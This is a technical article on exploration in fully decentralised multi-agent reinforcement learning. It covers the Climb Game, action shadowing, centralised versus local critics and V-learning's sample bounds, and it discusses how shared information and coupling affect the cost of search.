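# Exploration in fully decentralised multi-agent reinforcement learning, and how shared information changes the cost of search

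## How decentralised agents learn and what makes their search expensive

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. In the fully decentralised form, each agent learns only from its own observations, actions and rewards, and no central trainer pools the team's experience. This can be useful when nobody can see the whole system, or when agents join and leave while it runs, but it is commonly thought to make the search wasteful. *Contextual Knowledge Sharing in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Decentralized Communication and Coordination* (Du, Thudumu and colleagues, 2025) lists among the difficulties of decentralised training "exhaustive exploration due to the absence of a centralized coordinator and limited observability". In other words, agents try far too many things because nothing directs them and each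 one sees little of the environment.

Du and colleagues give this as the motivation for a knowledge-sharing method. It seems plausible, but it combines two causes, and whether either one makes search expensive depends a good deal on the task and on how cost is measured.

### Policies, critics and exploration

A reinforcement-learning agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. It repeats this many times and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over the long run. The agent chooses actions using its policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each action given what the agent has seen so far.

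Many methods pair the policy with a critic, which learns to estimate how much reward is still to come. After each step, the agent adds the reward it received to the critic's new estimate and compares the sum with the critic's earlier estimate. It then makes the action it took more likely if the sum is higher and less likely if it is lower. After training, the agent chooses actions without the critic.

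*Enhancing Diversity In Parallel Agents* (De Paola, Zamboni and colleagues, 2025) defines exploration as taking sub-optimal decisions to gather information about the task. The crudest method is to act at random a small fraction of the time. That works badly when rewards are rare, so many systems add an intrinsic reward, a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. A common bonus is one divided by the number of times the agent has met the situation, so it is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the second and 0.02 on the fiftieth.

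### Two robots and a door

The standard model of a cooperative team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2026) describes its parts in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. An example is a team of two robots searching a dark building for a heavy door that opens only if both push at the same moment.

- **Agents:** robots A and B, so the team size N is 2.
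- **States:** complete descriptions of the world at one moment, here the position of each robot and whether the door is open. A starting distribution gives the probability of each initial state.
- **Actions:** five for each robot, namely a step in one of four directions, or a push. A joint action is one choice per robot.
- **Transition function:** the probability of each next state, given the current state and the joint action.
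- **Reward function:** one number for the whole team, here 1 when the door opens and 0 otherwise.
- **Observations:** what each robot's sensor can register, here the squares next to it. An observation function gives the probability of each set of readings, so sensors may err.
- **Horizon or discount:** the number of steps in one attempt (an episode), say 50, or else a factor that makes later rewards count for less.

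Neither robot sees the state. Each has only its history, which is the sequence of its own actions and observations. Its local policy maps that history to an action. A joint policy consists of one local policy per robot. Solving the Dec-POMDP means finding the joint policy with the highest expected reward.

Solving a decentralised multi-agent problem exactly is extremely hard in the worst case. An exact solution takes polynomial time for a single agent that sees the whole state, and essentially exponential time for a single agent with a partial view. Amato notes that it takes essentially doubly exponential time for a team whose members each have their own partial view. Finding a decent policy, rather than an exact solution, may take far less computation.

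Learning adds a trouble of its own, because to robot A, robot B is part of the surroundings. Suppose both stand at the door. A's push opens it with exactly the probability that B pushes too: one in five while B acts at random, and zero if B has meanwhile learned to go elsewhere. For robots that can see the state, the transition probabilities that A faces are an average over B's policy π_B,

P_A(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b P(s′ | s, a, b) π_B(b | s),

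where s is the state, s′ the next state, and a and b the two robots' actions. They shift whenever B learns. Researchers call this non-stationarity. As Jiang, Su and Lu (2024), in *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out, it violates an assumption behind almost all existing reinforcement-learning methods. It can also lead to action shadowing, where a good action looks bad because the partner does not yet play its part.

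Novelty bonuses cause a different problem: they can send an agent to places its teammates have already explored. Suppose agent A has searched the east wing fifty times and agent B has never been there. B goes because its own count gives the wing the full bonus of 1, whereas a count kept for the whole team would make this the fifty-first visit, worth about 0.02. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer, 2026) describes such redundancy as the common result of rewarding agents for exploring individually, since none of them knows what its teammates are doing.

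### Who sees what

Three arrangements differ in what information the learning algorithm may use and what each agent has when it acts.

| Arrangement | What the learning algorithm uses | What robot A uses when it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Fully centralised learning | Both robots' histories and actions | Orders from a controller that has both histories |
| Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) | Both histories and actions, often the true state as well | A's own history |
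| Fully decentralised learning | For A: A's own history and actions, and the team reward | A's own history |

CTDE is the most common of these, and it typically uses a simulator that can reveal everything during training. Many CTDE systems use a centralised critic, which sees both robots' histories and actions, while a decentralised learner has only a local critic that sees its own. In *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, Amato (2024) knows of no formal definition of CTDE and counts any method that gives agents information or coordination during learning that they lack when they act.

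Authors disagree more sharply about the last row. Jiang and colleagues use "fully decentralised" strictly, to mean that agents may not share actions, experiences or network parameters during or after training. Du and colleagues use the same term for agents that communicate whenever they come within observation range, passing on observations and even learned parameters. The setting in which Du and colleagues diagnose exhaustive exploration is therefore not fully decentralised by the strict definition. Amato would call such systems "distributed" or "networked".

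Independent PPO, in which each agent runs a standard single-agent algorithm, is often cited as an example of decentralised learners doing well. Its usual implementations train one network shared by all agents, which Amato counts as centralised training for decentralised execution (CTDE), although he adds that versions without sharing can also perform well. Many decentralised methods also implicitly assume that all agents run the same algorithm and update at the same time on the same episodes. According to Amato, a centralised critic is theoretically equivalent to local critics under mild assumptions, so it is not a sure advantage.

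### Joint spaces, coupled tasks and parallel search

If each robot has five actions, two robots have 25 joint actions and ten have 5^10, or 9,765,625. Bista (2026) uses this last figure in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* to show why learning a separate value for every joint action is rarely practical. The number of joint states also grows exponentially with the number of robots. If each robot can stand in 100 places, two robots have 10,000 possible pairs of positions and ten have 10^20 combinations.

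Adding a coordinator would not remove this growth, because the coordinator would have to choose among the joint actions, while an independent learner keeps values for only its own five. For four agents with four actions and five possible observations each, and histories ten steps long, Amato counts about 10^23,517,968 deterministic joint policies when the agents are decentralised. For a central controller, the exponent alone has 29 digits. A controller can reduce the computation by choosing for one agent at a time, with each choice conditioned on the earlier ones. With ten robots, it then compares 50 options instead of 9,765,625, but this does not reveal which joint action earns a high reward.

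How much the growth slows the search depends on the reward. If the robots at the heavy door act at random, two robots push together with probability 1/25 at each step. If the door needs ten robots, and ten are there, the chance falls to 1 in 9,765,625. Opening the door is what Aydeniz and colleagues call a tightly coupled task, in which agents are rewarded only if some minimum number of them, the coupling factor, coordinate. Nine robots pushing a door that needs ten get no reward, so they learn no more than if they had stayed away.

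If the door is instead light enough for one robot to open, the chance that at least one of N robots pushes is 1 − (4/5)^N, which is 36% for two robots and 89% for ten. This is parallel search, where extra agents only add attempts. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) take the same contrast from Ivan Steiner's 1972 classification of group tasks in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*. In a disjunctive task, one member's success is enough, so a group of N independent members who each succeed with probability p succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. In a conjunctive task, the group does only as well as its weakest member.

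Team size alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard a coupled task is. At a door that needs any two robots, ten robots succeed in 62% of random steps, while two robots succeed in 4%. Adding agents makes a coupled task harder when the number that must cooperate also grows. *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), a theoretical treatment of collaborating AI agents, takes a similar view that the importance of its coordination mechanisms depends on the strength of the coupling, not the number of agents.

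Random exploration is also harder because decentralised agents choose their actions separately. For example, two robots may have to push the same heavy door, either the left or the right. If each tosses its own coin to choose, they match half the time. With a shared coin they would always match and still try both doors equally often. Independent policies can't do this, because the probability of a joint action is always the product of the individual probabilities. *A Cordial Sync* (2020) identifies this as a restriction on what decentralised teams can do. It also finds that growth in the number of joint actions is not a problem while agents act fairly independently, but becomes a serious obstacle when they are tightly coupled, because untrained policies then almost never reach a reward by chance.

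*Decentralized Diffusion Policy Learning for Enhanced Exploration in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Balim and Li, 2026) proves that, in one game, the team's probability of reaching its goal falls exponentially with the number of agents. Each agent picks a number. Small rewards lie near −0.5 and 0.5, a penalty pulls choices towards zero, and numbers near −0.5 give that agent a slight chance of success. The team reaches its goal state only if every agent succeeds. Each agent's policy is Gaussian, a bell curve with a single peak, and training narrows the curve around zero until the agent hardly ever samples numbers near −0.5. Each agent therefore has a probability of at most 0.45 of ever succeeding during training, and N agents reach the goal with probability at most 0.45^N, which is about 20% for two agents and 0.03% for ten.

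The theorem covers one constructed game with particular settings. The failure comes from the shape of the policy, a weakness that each agent already had on its own and that coupling multiplied. In a simulation with two agents, policies that could have several peaks found the high reward, while the Gaussian ones stayed near zero.

Agents that search in parallel can waste effort by collecting overlapping data. *K-Myriad* (2026) distinguishes agents that share one environment, where they can interfere with each other, from agents that each have their own replica. Separate replicas prevent interference, but the agents can still repeat each other's exploration. De Paola and colleagues note that N identical agents in N copies of a simulator collect data N times faster, but that this mainly saves computing time, because the data are no more varied than one agent would have gathered in the same total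 number of steps. If the agents' policies differ, the pooled data can cover more situations for the same number of samples.

### What agents can share, and when

Information can pass between agents in several forms, some of which make sense only while they are still learning.

| What passes | In the door example | When |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | A raw sensor reading from the east corridor | Training, execution or both |
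| Novelty scores | One number for how new a robot finds its situation | Training, where it alters the intrinsic reward |
| Trajectories | The full record of an attempt: observations, actions, rewards | Training |
| Policy parameters | The numbers that define a robot's trained network | Training |
| Messages | A signal such as "push now", with a fixed or learned meaning | Training, execution or both |

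Amato explains that if communication were instant, noiseless and without overhead, agents should share every observation at every step, and the team would then face a centralised problem. But real channels have overhead. When every agent messages every other, ten agents send 90 messages a round and a hundred send 9,900. Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, names this overhead as the main weakness of fully connected schemes. Du and colleagues warn that shared observations bring in irrelevant material, which makes learning harder for the receiver, and that reports go out of date when obstacles move. Bista notes that when messages are learned, the channel itself can also become non-stationary.

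Agents that cannot exchange messages still get some information from one another. A robot that sees its partner waiting by a wall learns something about the wall, and in the usual cooperative setting every agent receives a team reward that depends on what all of them did.

### Measuring the cost of exploration

"Exhaustive" needs a unit, and researchers use several that can disagree.

The simplest way to measure search is to count the environment steps the team needs to reach a given success rate, such as opening the door in 90% of attempts. One step of a ten-robot team includes ten robots' actions, so anyone comparing teams of different sizes has to state whether they are counting team steps or individual ones.

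Regret is the reward lost during learning compared with acting optimally from the start. If an optimal agent would earn 1 in every episode and a learner fails and earns 0 in 40 of its first 100, the learner's regret over those episodes is 40. Regret per agent is the team's total regret divided by the number of agents, N. When agents search in parallel without sharing information, a larger team tends to reach its first success sooner, but regret per agent does not fall because each agent still has to learn everything itself.

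Experimenters can instead fix each team's budget of interaction, computation or money and record how often the team succeeds. Here too, it matters whether the budget is per agent or for the whole team, since a fixed allowance per agent gives a larger team a larger total budget.

The last measure is the number of independent agents that would match a communicating team. If one agent alone succeeds with probability p and the team with probability P, the equivalent number is ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p). When p = 0.2, a team of four that succeeds 80% of the time is equivalent to about seven independent agents. If the team succeeds only half the time, it is equivalent to about three, so its members would have done better without communicating.

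The formula assumes that p is the same for every problem, which is often false. Fortuna and Bertalanič ran copies of 13 language models on grade-school mathematics, where a single copy answered correctly 34.3% of the time on average. If every copy had that chance on every problem, at least one of thirty would almost certainly be right. But at least one was right on only 54.4% of problems, because copies of a model tend to fail on the same ones. For averaged judgements, Fortuna and Bertalanič express this overlap as an effective team size, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors. At ρ = 0.1, thirty agents have an effective team size of less than eight, and adding more agents cannot raise it above ten. A safer comparison is therefore to run N agents separately on the same problems and keep the best result, a baseline called best-of-N.

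## The Climb Game: why local critics miss the best joint action

Action shadowing can occur with just two agents that each make one choice per round. Claus and Boutilier (1998) demonstrated this in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* with the climbing game, which later authors usually call the Climb Game. One agent picks a row, the other picks a column, and both receive the payoff where the two meet.

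| | Column player: u1 | Column player: u2 | Column player: u3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row player: u1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row player: u2** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Row player: u3** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The highest reward is 11, which the agents receive when both play u1. The agents do not have access to the payoff table, and an independent learner observes its own action and the reward that follows, but not its partner's action.

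### What each action seems to be worth

The game has no states or observations, so a local critic has three values to learn, one for each action. Suppose both agents begin by choosing at random. When the row player picks u1, it receives 11, −30 or 0 equally often, so its average reward is (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or about −6.33. The averages for the other two actions are calculated the same way.

| Action | Average for the row player | Average for the column player |
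|---|---|---|
| u1 | −6.33 | −6.33 |
| u2 | −5.67 | −7.67 |
| u3 | 1.67 | 3.67 |

Both agents therefore shift towards u3, although u3 can never yield a reward above 6. As each plays u1 less often, the other has even less reason to play it.

The two values for u3, 3.7 and 1.7, differ because the payoff table is not symmetric. The row player gets 0, 0 or 5 from u3, while the column player gets 0, 6 or 5. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) prints both values for the same agent. An extended version, *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024), correctly lists 3.7 for the column player and 1.7 for the row player.

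How often would the partner have to play u1 before u1 looked best? Let the column player choose u1 with probability p and split the rest evenly between u2 and u3. The row player's averages for u1 and u3 are then

u1: 11p − 30(1 − p)/2 = 26p − 15

u3: 5(1 − p)/2 = 2.5 − 2.5p

These are equal at p = 17.5/28.5, so the column player must choose u1 about 61% of the time. At that point u2 has a much lower expected payoff. u3 pays the column player better, so the column player needs its partner to choose u1 about 65% of the time.

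The thresholds also depend on what the partner does in the remaining rounds. If it always plays u2, they rise to 73% for the row player and 77% for the column player, because every mismatch gives a reward of −30. If it always plays u3, they fall to 31% for both, still much more often than an agent that has settled on u3 would try u1 by accident.

### Settling for 5 or 7

Claus and Boutilier ran the game with Q-learning, a method in which an agent keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action. Their agents chose almost at random at first, then gradually favoured the actions with the highest estimates. They first settled on both playing u3, which pays 5. The row player then learned that u2 earns 6 against a partner that plays u3. After the row player switched, the column player moved to u2 too, and the pair stayed there with a payoff of 7.

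Each move on this path was an improvement one agent could make alone. No such move leads from (u2, u2) to (u1, u1), because the first agent to switch takes the team from 7 to −30. Both pairs are Nash equilibria, so neither agent can gain by changing its action alone. Claus and Boutilier argue that their learners will almost surely converge to an equilibrium, but it may not be the best one.

Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) formally define this trap in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*. A joint action shadows an equilibrium if some agent can get a lower payoff by unilaterally deviating from the equilibrium than any agent can get by unilaterally deviating from that joint action. An agent that deviates from (u1, u1) may get −30, while one that deviates from (u3, u3) gets at least 0, so (u3, u3) shadows (u1, u1). It also shadows (u2, u2).

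Ordinary independent Q-learning does sometimes find the best joint action. It did so in 16% of 500 trials after Matignon and colleagues tuned its exploration schedule as well as they could.

### Why agents rarely explore together

Suppose the two agents have settled on (u3, u3), and each explores in 10% of rounds by picking one of the three actions at random. Both explore in the same round 1% of the time, and both pick u1 about once in 900 rounds. In general, if each of N agents explores with probability e, all N explore at once with probability e^N. For five agents at the same 10% rate, this is one round in 100,000, and all five would pick the first of three actions about once in 24 million rounds.

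Exploration by only some of the agents is much more common. The probability that at least one agent explores, which Matignon and colleagues call the global exploration, is 1 − (1 − e)^N. If each agent explores 10% of the time, this probability is 19% for two agents and 65% for ten. Larger teams are therefore disturbed more often by their members' exploration, and their agents less often all explore at once, as they need to.

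Exploring more would not raise the average reward for u1 in the Climb Game. If the partner normally plays u3 and explores with probability e, it plays u1 and u2 with probability e/3 each. Against those actions, u1 earns 11 and −30 respectively, so its average reward is (11 − 30)e/3, or about −6.33e, which is negative at any exploration rate above zero.

Exploring less over time also makes it harder for agents to leave a suboptimal equilibrium. Claus and Boutilier's convergence argument needs exploration to fade so that agents become unlikely to experiment at the same time and upset an equilibrium. But a pair stuck at (u2, u2) can reach (u1, u1) without a loss only if both agents switch at the same time.

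### The hope for centralised critics

The local critic seems to be at fault, because it mixes the three possible payoffs for u1, which are 11, −30 and 0. A centralised critic would keep a separate value for each of the nine joint actions, so it could record that (u1, u1) is worth 11.

Two systems made this design popular. MADDPG, which Lowe and colleagues introduced in 2017, gives each agent its own centralised critic. COMA, from Foerster and colleagues, gives the team one centralised critic and uses it to estimate how much each agent's action contributed. Lowe and colleagues suggested that giving the critic extra information eases learning and helps agents coordinate. Later papers suggested that centralised critics also speed up training, stabilise it and reduce variance. Lyu and colleagues object that these papers did not compare their methods with versions using local critics.

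### Why the expected gradient is the same

Lyu and colleagues proved in 2021 that the two kinds of critic push decentralised policies in the same direction on average. They extended the proof in 2024. It compares two values for agent i:

- **Q(h, a)**, from the centralised critic, is the expected future reward given all agents' histories h and all their actions a.
- **Q_i(h_i, a_i)**, from the local critic, is the expected future reward given only agent i's own history h_i and action a_i.

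The local critic learns from the same team rewards as the centralised one, but it cannot tell apart cases that differ only in what the other agents saw or did. After enough training, it therefore holds the average of the centralised values over those cases, weighted by how often they occur under the current policies:

Q_i(h_i, a_i) = E[ Q(h, a) | h_i, a_i ].

The proof uses the Bellman equation to show that training ends at this average. The equation defines the value of a situation in terms of the immediate reward and the value of the next situation. When future rewards are discounted, the local critic's equation has exactly one solution. The average satisfies this equation, so it is that solution.

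The policy update multiplies a critic's value by ∇ log π_i(a_i | h_i), which is the direction in which to change agent i's policy to make the chosen action more likely. With a centralised critic, the expected update, leaving out a constant factor, is

g = E[ Q(h, a) ∇ log π_i(a_i | h_i) ].

The direction depends only on agent i's own history and action. The averaging over everyone else can therefore be done first, without touching the direction:

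g = E[ E[ Q(h, a) | h_i, a_i ] ∇ log π_i(a_i | h_i) ] = E[ Q_i(h_i, a_i) ∇ log π_i(a_i | h_i) ].

The last expression is the expected update with a local critic, which averages over the partner's actions as it learns. With a centralised critic, this averaging happens while the policy learns, because agent i's policy cannot depend on its partner's next action.

In the Climb Game, the centralised critic correctly gives (u1, u1) a value of 11. But when the row player tries u1 against a partner acting at random, the critic returns 11, −30 and 0 equally often. The average for u1 is still −6.33, and u3 still has the highest average.

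COMA's contribution estimate does not change this. It takes the centralised value of the joint action and subtracts the average value of the agent's own possible actions, with the partner's action held fixed. When both agents choose at random, this adds 3.44 to each of the row player's three averages, giving −2.89 for u1, −2.22 for u2 and 5.11 for u3, so u3 still has the highest average.

### What the centralised critic adds to the noise

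The equality concerns averages, but an agent learns from samples. Lyu and colleagues also proved that the updates from a centralised critic vary at least as much as those from a local critic. The difference in variance is, again up to a constant factor,

E[ Var( Q(h, a) | h_i, a_i ) × |∇ log π_i(a_i | h_i)|² ],

which can't be negative. It is zero only if the other agents' histories and actions make no difference to the value wherever the policy can still change. When the row player picks u1 against a random partner, a converged local critic always returns −6.33. The centralised critic's values of 11, −30 and 0 have a variance of about 300.

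The noise can also come from what partners observe. In a one-step example called the Guess Game, each of two agents sees a random binary signal and must guess the other's signal. The team gets 10 if both guess correctly, −10 if both are wrong and 0 otherwise. A local critic correctly gives every guess a value of 0, because an agent has no information about its partner's signal. The centralised critic receives both signals, so its value varies between 10, 0 and −10, with a variance of 50 that cannot help either agent guess better.

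Subtracting COMA's baseline removes little of this kind of noise. Xiao, Lyu and Amato (2021), in *Local Advantage Actor-Critic for Robust Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the baseline averages over the agent's own actions but keeps its partners' actions as they happened. For the row player's u1 in the Climb Game, the subtraction lowers the variance only from about 300 to about 262.

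### When the assumptions fail

The theorems assume that both critics have converged to the true values for the current policies. In practice the policies keep changing and the critics lag behind them. This lag is the best argument for centralised critics. In the Climb Game, the reward for (u1, u1) is 11 whatever the agents' policies are, so a centralised critic can learn it from a few samples. A local critic has to estimate an average reward that changes whenever the partner's policy does. Xiao and colleagues name stable learning targets as the main advantage of centralised critics.

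Lyu and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance. A local critic that lags behind the other agents' current policies gives consistent but outdated estimates, while a centralised critic tends to be more accurate but passes more noise to the policy. Adding agents makes both problems worse, because the local critic's targets become noisier, the centralised critic has more inputs to handle, and the policy it trains must average over the behaviour of more partners.

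The equality also requires a critic that sees the agents' histories. Many systems instead give the critic only the true state of the environment, which is usually more compact. In *A Deeper Understanding of State-Based Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2022) prove that this can bias the update and illustrate the problem with a task called Dec-Tiger.

In Dec-Tiger, two agents face two doors, one of which hides a tiger. They can listen, for a reward of −2, or open a door. Listening indicates the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. The agents get 20 if both open the safe door, −50 if both open the tiger's door, and −100 if they open different doors. Suppose each has listened once and heard the tiger on the right. Together, these observations make it 97% likely that the tiger is there, and under a policy of listening twice before opening a door,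 listening again is worth about 13.9.

A state-based critic instead gives listening a value of −16.175, wherever the tiger is. It averages over all the histories that could accompany that state, including those in which the agents heard conflicting sounds or had not listened at all, so its value does not reflect what the agents have learned. This matters for exploration because agents trained this way may get no credit for gathering information. A critic that takes both the histories and the state as input avoids this bias, but its updates have at least as much variance as those from a critic that uses only the histories.

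The bias of a state-based critic can occasionally help. In Move Box, two agents must push a heavy box together to either a near target worth 10 or a far one worth 100. Teams with history-based critics, whether local or centralised, settled for the near target. Lyu and colleagues found that teams with a state-based critic reached the far one. They present this as a special case, and in a recycling task that also needed cooperation, the state-based critic failed like the others.

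### What happened in experiments

Lyu and colleagues ran each method 50 times on the Climb Game. Teams with local critics and teams with centralised critics both converged to (u3, u3), for a reward of 5. A central controller, which chose the joint action directly, always found (u1, u1).

These teams stopped at a payoff of 5, whereas Claus and Boutilier's learners went on to 7. The different learning methods may explain this. If the column player splits its other plays evenly between u1 and u2, the row player expects more from u2 than from u3 only once the column player chooses u3 more than 92% of the time. By then, a policy trained by gradient updates may hardly ever try u2.

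Lyu and colleagues also compared history-based critics on larger tasks, generally with 20 runs per method.

| Task | What the agents must do | Local against centralised critic |
|---|---|---|
| Move Box | Push a box together to a target worth 10 or 100 | Both settled for 10 |
| Dec-Tiger | Listen, then open the same safe door | Local did better |
| Cleaner | Split up to cover a maze with two paths | Local did better |
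| Find Treasure, Cross, Antipodal | Reach target positions, with brief coordination | Local was more reliable |
| Capture Target | Catch a moving target at the same moment | Centralised fell behind as the grid grew to 12 by 12 |
| Go Together, Merge, Predator and Prey, Small Box Pushing, StarCraft | Various forms of joint movement, pushing or combat | Similar |

The failures in Dec-Tiger and Cleaner fit the variance result. In Dec-Tiger, the teams with a centralised critic stopped listening and opened an agreed door at once, which earns −15 on average but avoids the loss of 100 for opening different doors. In Cleaner, which rewards agents for stepping onto new squares, both centrally trained agents took the longer path and left the other one uncleaned, duplicating search in a way that centralised training is often expected to prevent. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to noisy updates, which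 made the policies too unstable for the agents to divide the maze.

On most tasks, however, the choice made little difference. These experiments come from one group at Northeastern University and mostly use small environments.

The StarCraft benchmark, in which each agent controls one unit in a battle, helps explain why state-based critics became standard. When Lyu and colleagues tested COMA with different critics, the state-based version performed best in most scenarios. Distant units rarely affect what an agent should do in these battles, so its latest observation is often enough and the bias is small. A state-based critic could therefore do well on this benchmark and still fail on a task where agents must gather and remember information.

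Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used policy-gradient method. Independent PPO gives each agent a local critic, while its counterpart MAPPO uses a centralised critic that receives both history and state. Lyu and colleagues cite benchmarks that Yu and colleagues published in 2022, in which independent PPO performed strongly and centralised critics sometimes limited the policies' performance.

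Those results agree with the theory but are not a clean test of it. The usual implementations of independent PPO share one network among the agents. PPO also limits how far one batch of data can move the policy. This limit works differently for positive and negative estimates, so the expected gradients need not be exactly equal.

### Valuing the best joint action and choosing it

A centralised critic can make values easier to learn and can record that (u1, u1) gives a reward of 11, but it does not make the agents try u1 together. It can learn the value of a joint action only from data on that action or on one similar enough to generalise from, and in a large team random choices rarely produce any particular joint action.

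Separate agents could carry out the best policy without shared randomness, since both can play u1 every round. The central controller succeeds because it chooses by comparing joint actions, whereas decentralised agents compare the average returns of their own actions.

Claus and Boutilier found this limitation in 1998. They tested "joint action learners", which observe their partners' actions and learn a value for every combination. These agents did only slightly better than independent learners in a simple coordination game. They knew the reward for each combination, but they still rated their own actions by averaging over what they expected their partners to do.

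Claus and Boutilier then changed how these agents used the joint values. One rule rated each action by the best reward it could bring if the partner cooperated. This did badly in a game with two equally good combinations and a penalty of 10 for mismatched choices, because the agents could not coordinate on one combination. A second rule multiplied that best reward by the estimated probability that the partner would make the matching choice. A third gave equal weight to the best reward and the ordinary average. Both reached a best combination every time.

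In the Climb Game with random partners, the multiplying rule gives u1 a value of 11/3, or 3.67, for both agents. The value of u2 is 2.33 for both, and the value of u3 is 1.67 for the row player and 2 for the column player. Both agents would therefore start by favouring u1. Under the equal-weight rule, they would still favour u3 because the average reward for u1 is so low. They would have to give the best reward at least two-thirds of the weight for u1 to rank first for both.

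These rules require each agent to see what its partner did, a modest form of shared information. Xiao and colleagues instead use a centralised critic to help train the local ones. When a local critic estimates future reward, their method picks the agents' next actions jointly, favouring combinations that the centralised critic rates highly. This might help in longer tasks, but the Climb Game ends after one choice, so there is no next action to pick.

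Claus and Boutilier were too pessimistic in thinking that little could be done for independent learners, which never see their partners' actions. In Matignon and colleagues' trials, independent learners that ignored disappointing rewards found (u1, u1) every time, although the same method usually failed when the rewards were random. A novelty bonus can also bring agents back to actions they have neglected, but if each agent receives it separately, they still have to try u1 in the same round.

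## Learning with no communication: V-learning and its limits

Independent learners can settle on a poor joint action, but the number of episodes they need does not always grow exponentially with the number of agents. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) proves that agents can learn without exchanging messages in a number of episodes that depends on the size of the largest individual action set and barely on the number of agents. The proof allows each agent its own reward, so it also covers teams with a shared one. But it guarantees only that the agents reach a kind of equilibrium, which may be far worse than the team's best joint policy.

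### How V-learning works

In this setting, an episode lasts H steps, the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and there are S states. Each agent sees the current state and its own actions and rewards, and does not need to see what the others do.

For each state and step, a V-learning agent stores an estimate of the reward still to come, a count of its visits, and a probability for each of its own actions. It stores no values for joint actions. With six agents and five actions each, it stores seven numbers per state and step, while a table of joint-action values would need 15,625.

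The value estimates start at the highest total still possible, which is 50 at the first step of a 50-step episode. All actions start out equally likely. At each step the agent then does three things:

1. It draws an action from its policy for the current state and step, observes the reward r and the next state, and adds one to its visit count t.
2. It updates its value estimate V using the next state's value V′ and a bonus β: V ← (1 − α)V + α(r + V′ + β). The weight α is (H + 1)/(H + t), so in a 50-step episode the first visit replaces the starting value completely and the hundredth has a weight of 0.34. If the result exceeds the highest possible total, the agent cuts it back to that total.
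3. It passes its action and a loss, (H − r − V′)/H, to a bandit algorithm, which returns a new policy for that state and step. The better the outcome, the smaller the loss.

The bonus is roughly proportional to √(H³A/t), where A is the agent's number of actions. It keeps estimates high for states the agent has rarely visited, which encourages the agent to return to them.

A bandit problem is a repeated choice between actions with unknown payoffs. V-learning uses an adversarial bandit algorithm, which makes no assumption about how the payoffs arise and allows them to change every round. Such an algorithm guarantees that, over time, the learner does nearly as well as if it had always played its best single action. V-learning can therefore cope with non-stationarity, because the algorithm treats payoff changes caused by a partner's new policy like any others.

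The proof requires all agents to run V-learning. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) note in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* that learning to do well against arbitrary opponents can take time exponential in the number of steps in the game.

### Coarse correlated equilibrium and the shared seed

V-learning leads to an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. An exact coarse correlated equilibrium is a joint policy, possibly with shared randomness, under which no agent can expect to gain if it alone switches to another policy. The agent must choose that policy before it sees the outcome of the shared randomness. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, an agent can expect to gain at most ε by switching. A Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium in which the agents randomise separately.

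The shared randomness matters because the learned policy is a mixture of the agents' past behaviour. Suppose the two robots that must push the same door both pushed the left door in half their training episodes and the right door in the other half. If each robot independently picks a random past episode to imitate, they will choose different doors half the time. Shared randomness lets them pick the same episode, so they always push the same door.

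To execute the policy, the agents first draw a training episode at random. At each step, they look up the visits to the current state before that episode, draw one at random with more weight on recent visits, and act with the policies they had at that visit. The episode of that visit then replaces the earlier one for the next step. All agents must make the same draws, so in Jin and colleagues' method they receive a shared random seed before execution starts and need no further messages.

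Each agent has to store the policies it used throughout training, so memory grows with the number of episodes. Total memory is still proportional to the sum of the sizes of the agents' action sets, whereas a table of probabilities for every joint action would grow with the product of those sizes.

### How the cost grows with the team

To reach an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, V-learning needs at most about

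H⁵ S A_max / ε²

episodes, where A_max is the size of the largest individual action set. This leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, and the number of agents appears only in a logarithm. Jin and colleagues compare this with an earlier centralised method, whose bound is H⁴ S² A₁A₂…A_N / ε². The product in that bound is the size of the joint action space.

Song, Mei and Bai (2021), in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*, independently obtained a similar result for coarse correlated equilibria. Nash equilibria are harder to learn when agents have different rewards. In the worst case, any algorithm needs a number of samples exponential in N to find an approximate Nash equilibrium, even with two actions per agent and noiseless payoffs. For teams with a shared reward, the paper gives an algorithm whose sample requirement grows with the sum of the action-set sizes.

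| What the agents learn | How the bound depends on action sets | Factor for six agents with five actions |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse correlated equilibrium, by V-learning | Largest set | 5 |
| Correlated equilibrium, by V-learning | Largest set, squared | 25 |
| Nash equilibrium of a team with a shared reward | Sum of the sets | 30 |
| Any of these equilibria, by the earlier centralised method | Product of the sets | 15,625 |

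A correlated equilibrium is stricter than a coarse correlated equilibrium. It requires that no agent can gain by changing its action even after it learns which action the shared randomness assigned to it.

These factors describe how the bounds grow, but the bounds themselves can still be very large. For a 50-step episode, H⁵ is 312.5 million. Jin and colleagues cite a lower bound of H³ S A_max / ε², so it may be possible to reduce H⁵ to H³.

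The number of states, S, is a more serious limitation for large teams. If a state includes every robot's position, S grows exponentially with the number of robots. V-learning avoids the exponential growth in joint actions but not in joint states. It also assumes that each agent sees the whole state, but the robots searching a dark building can't.

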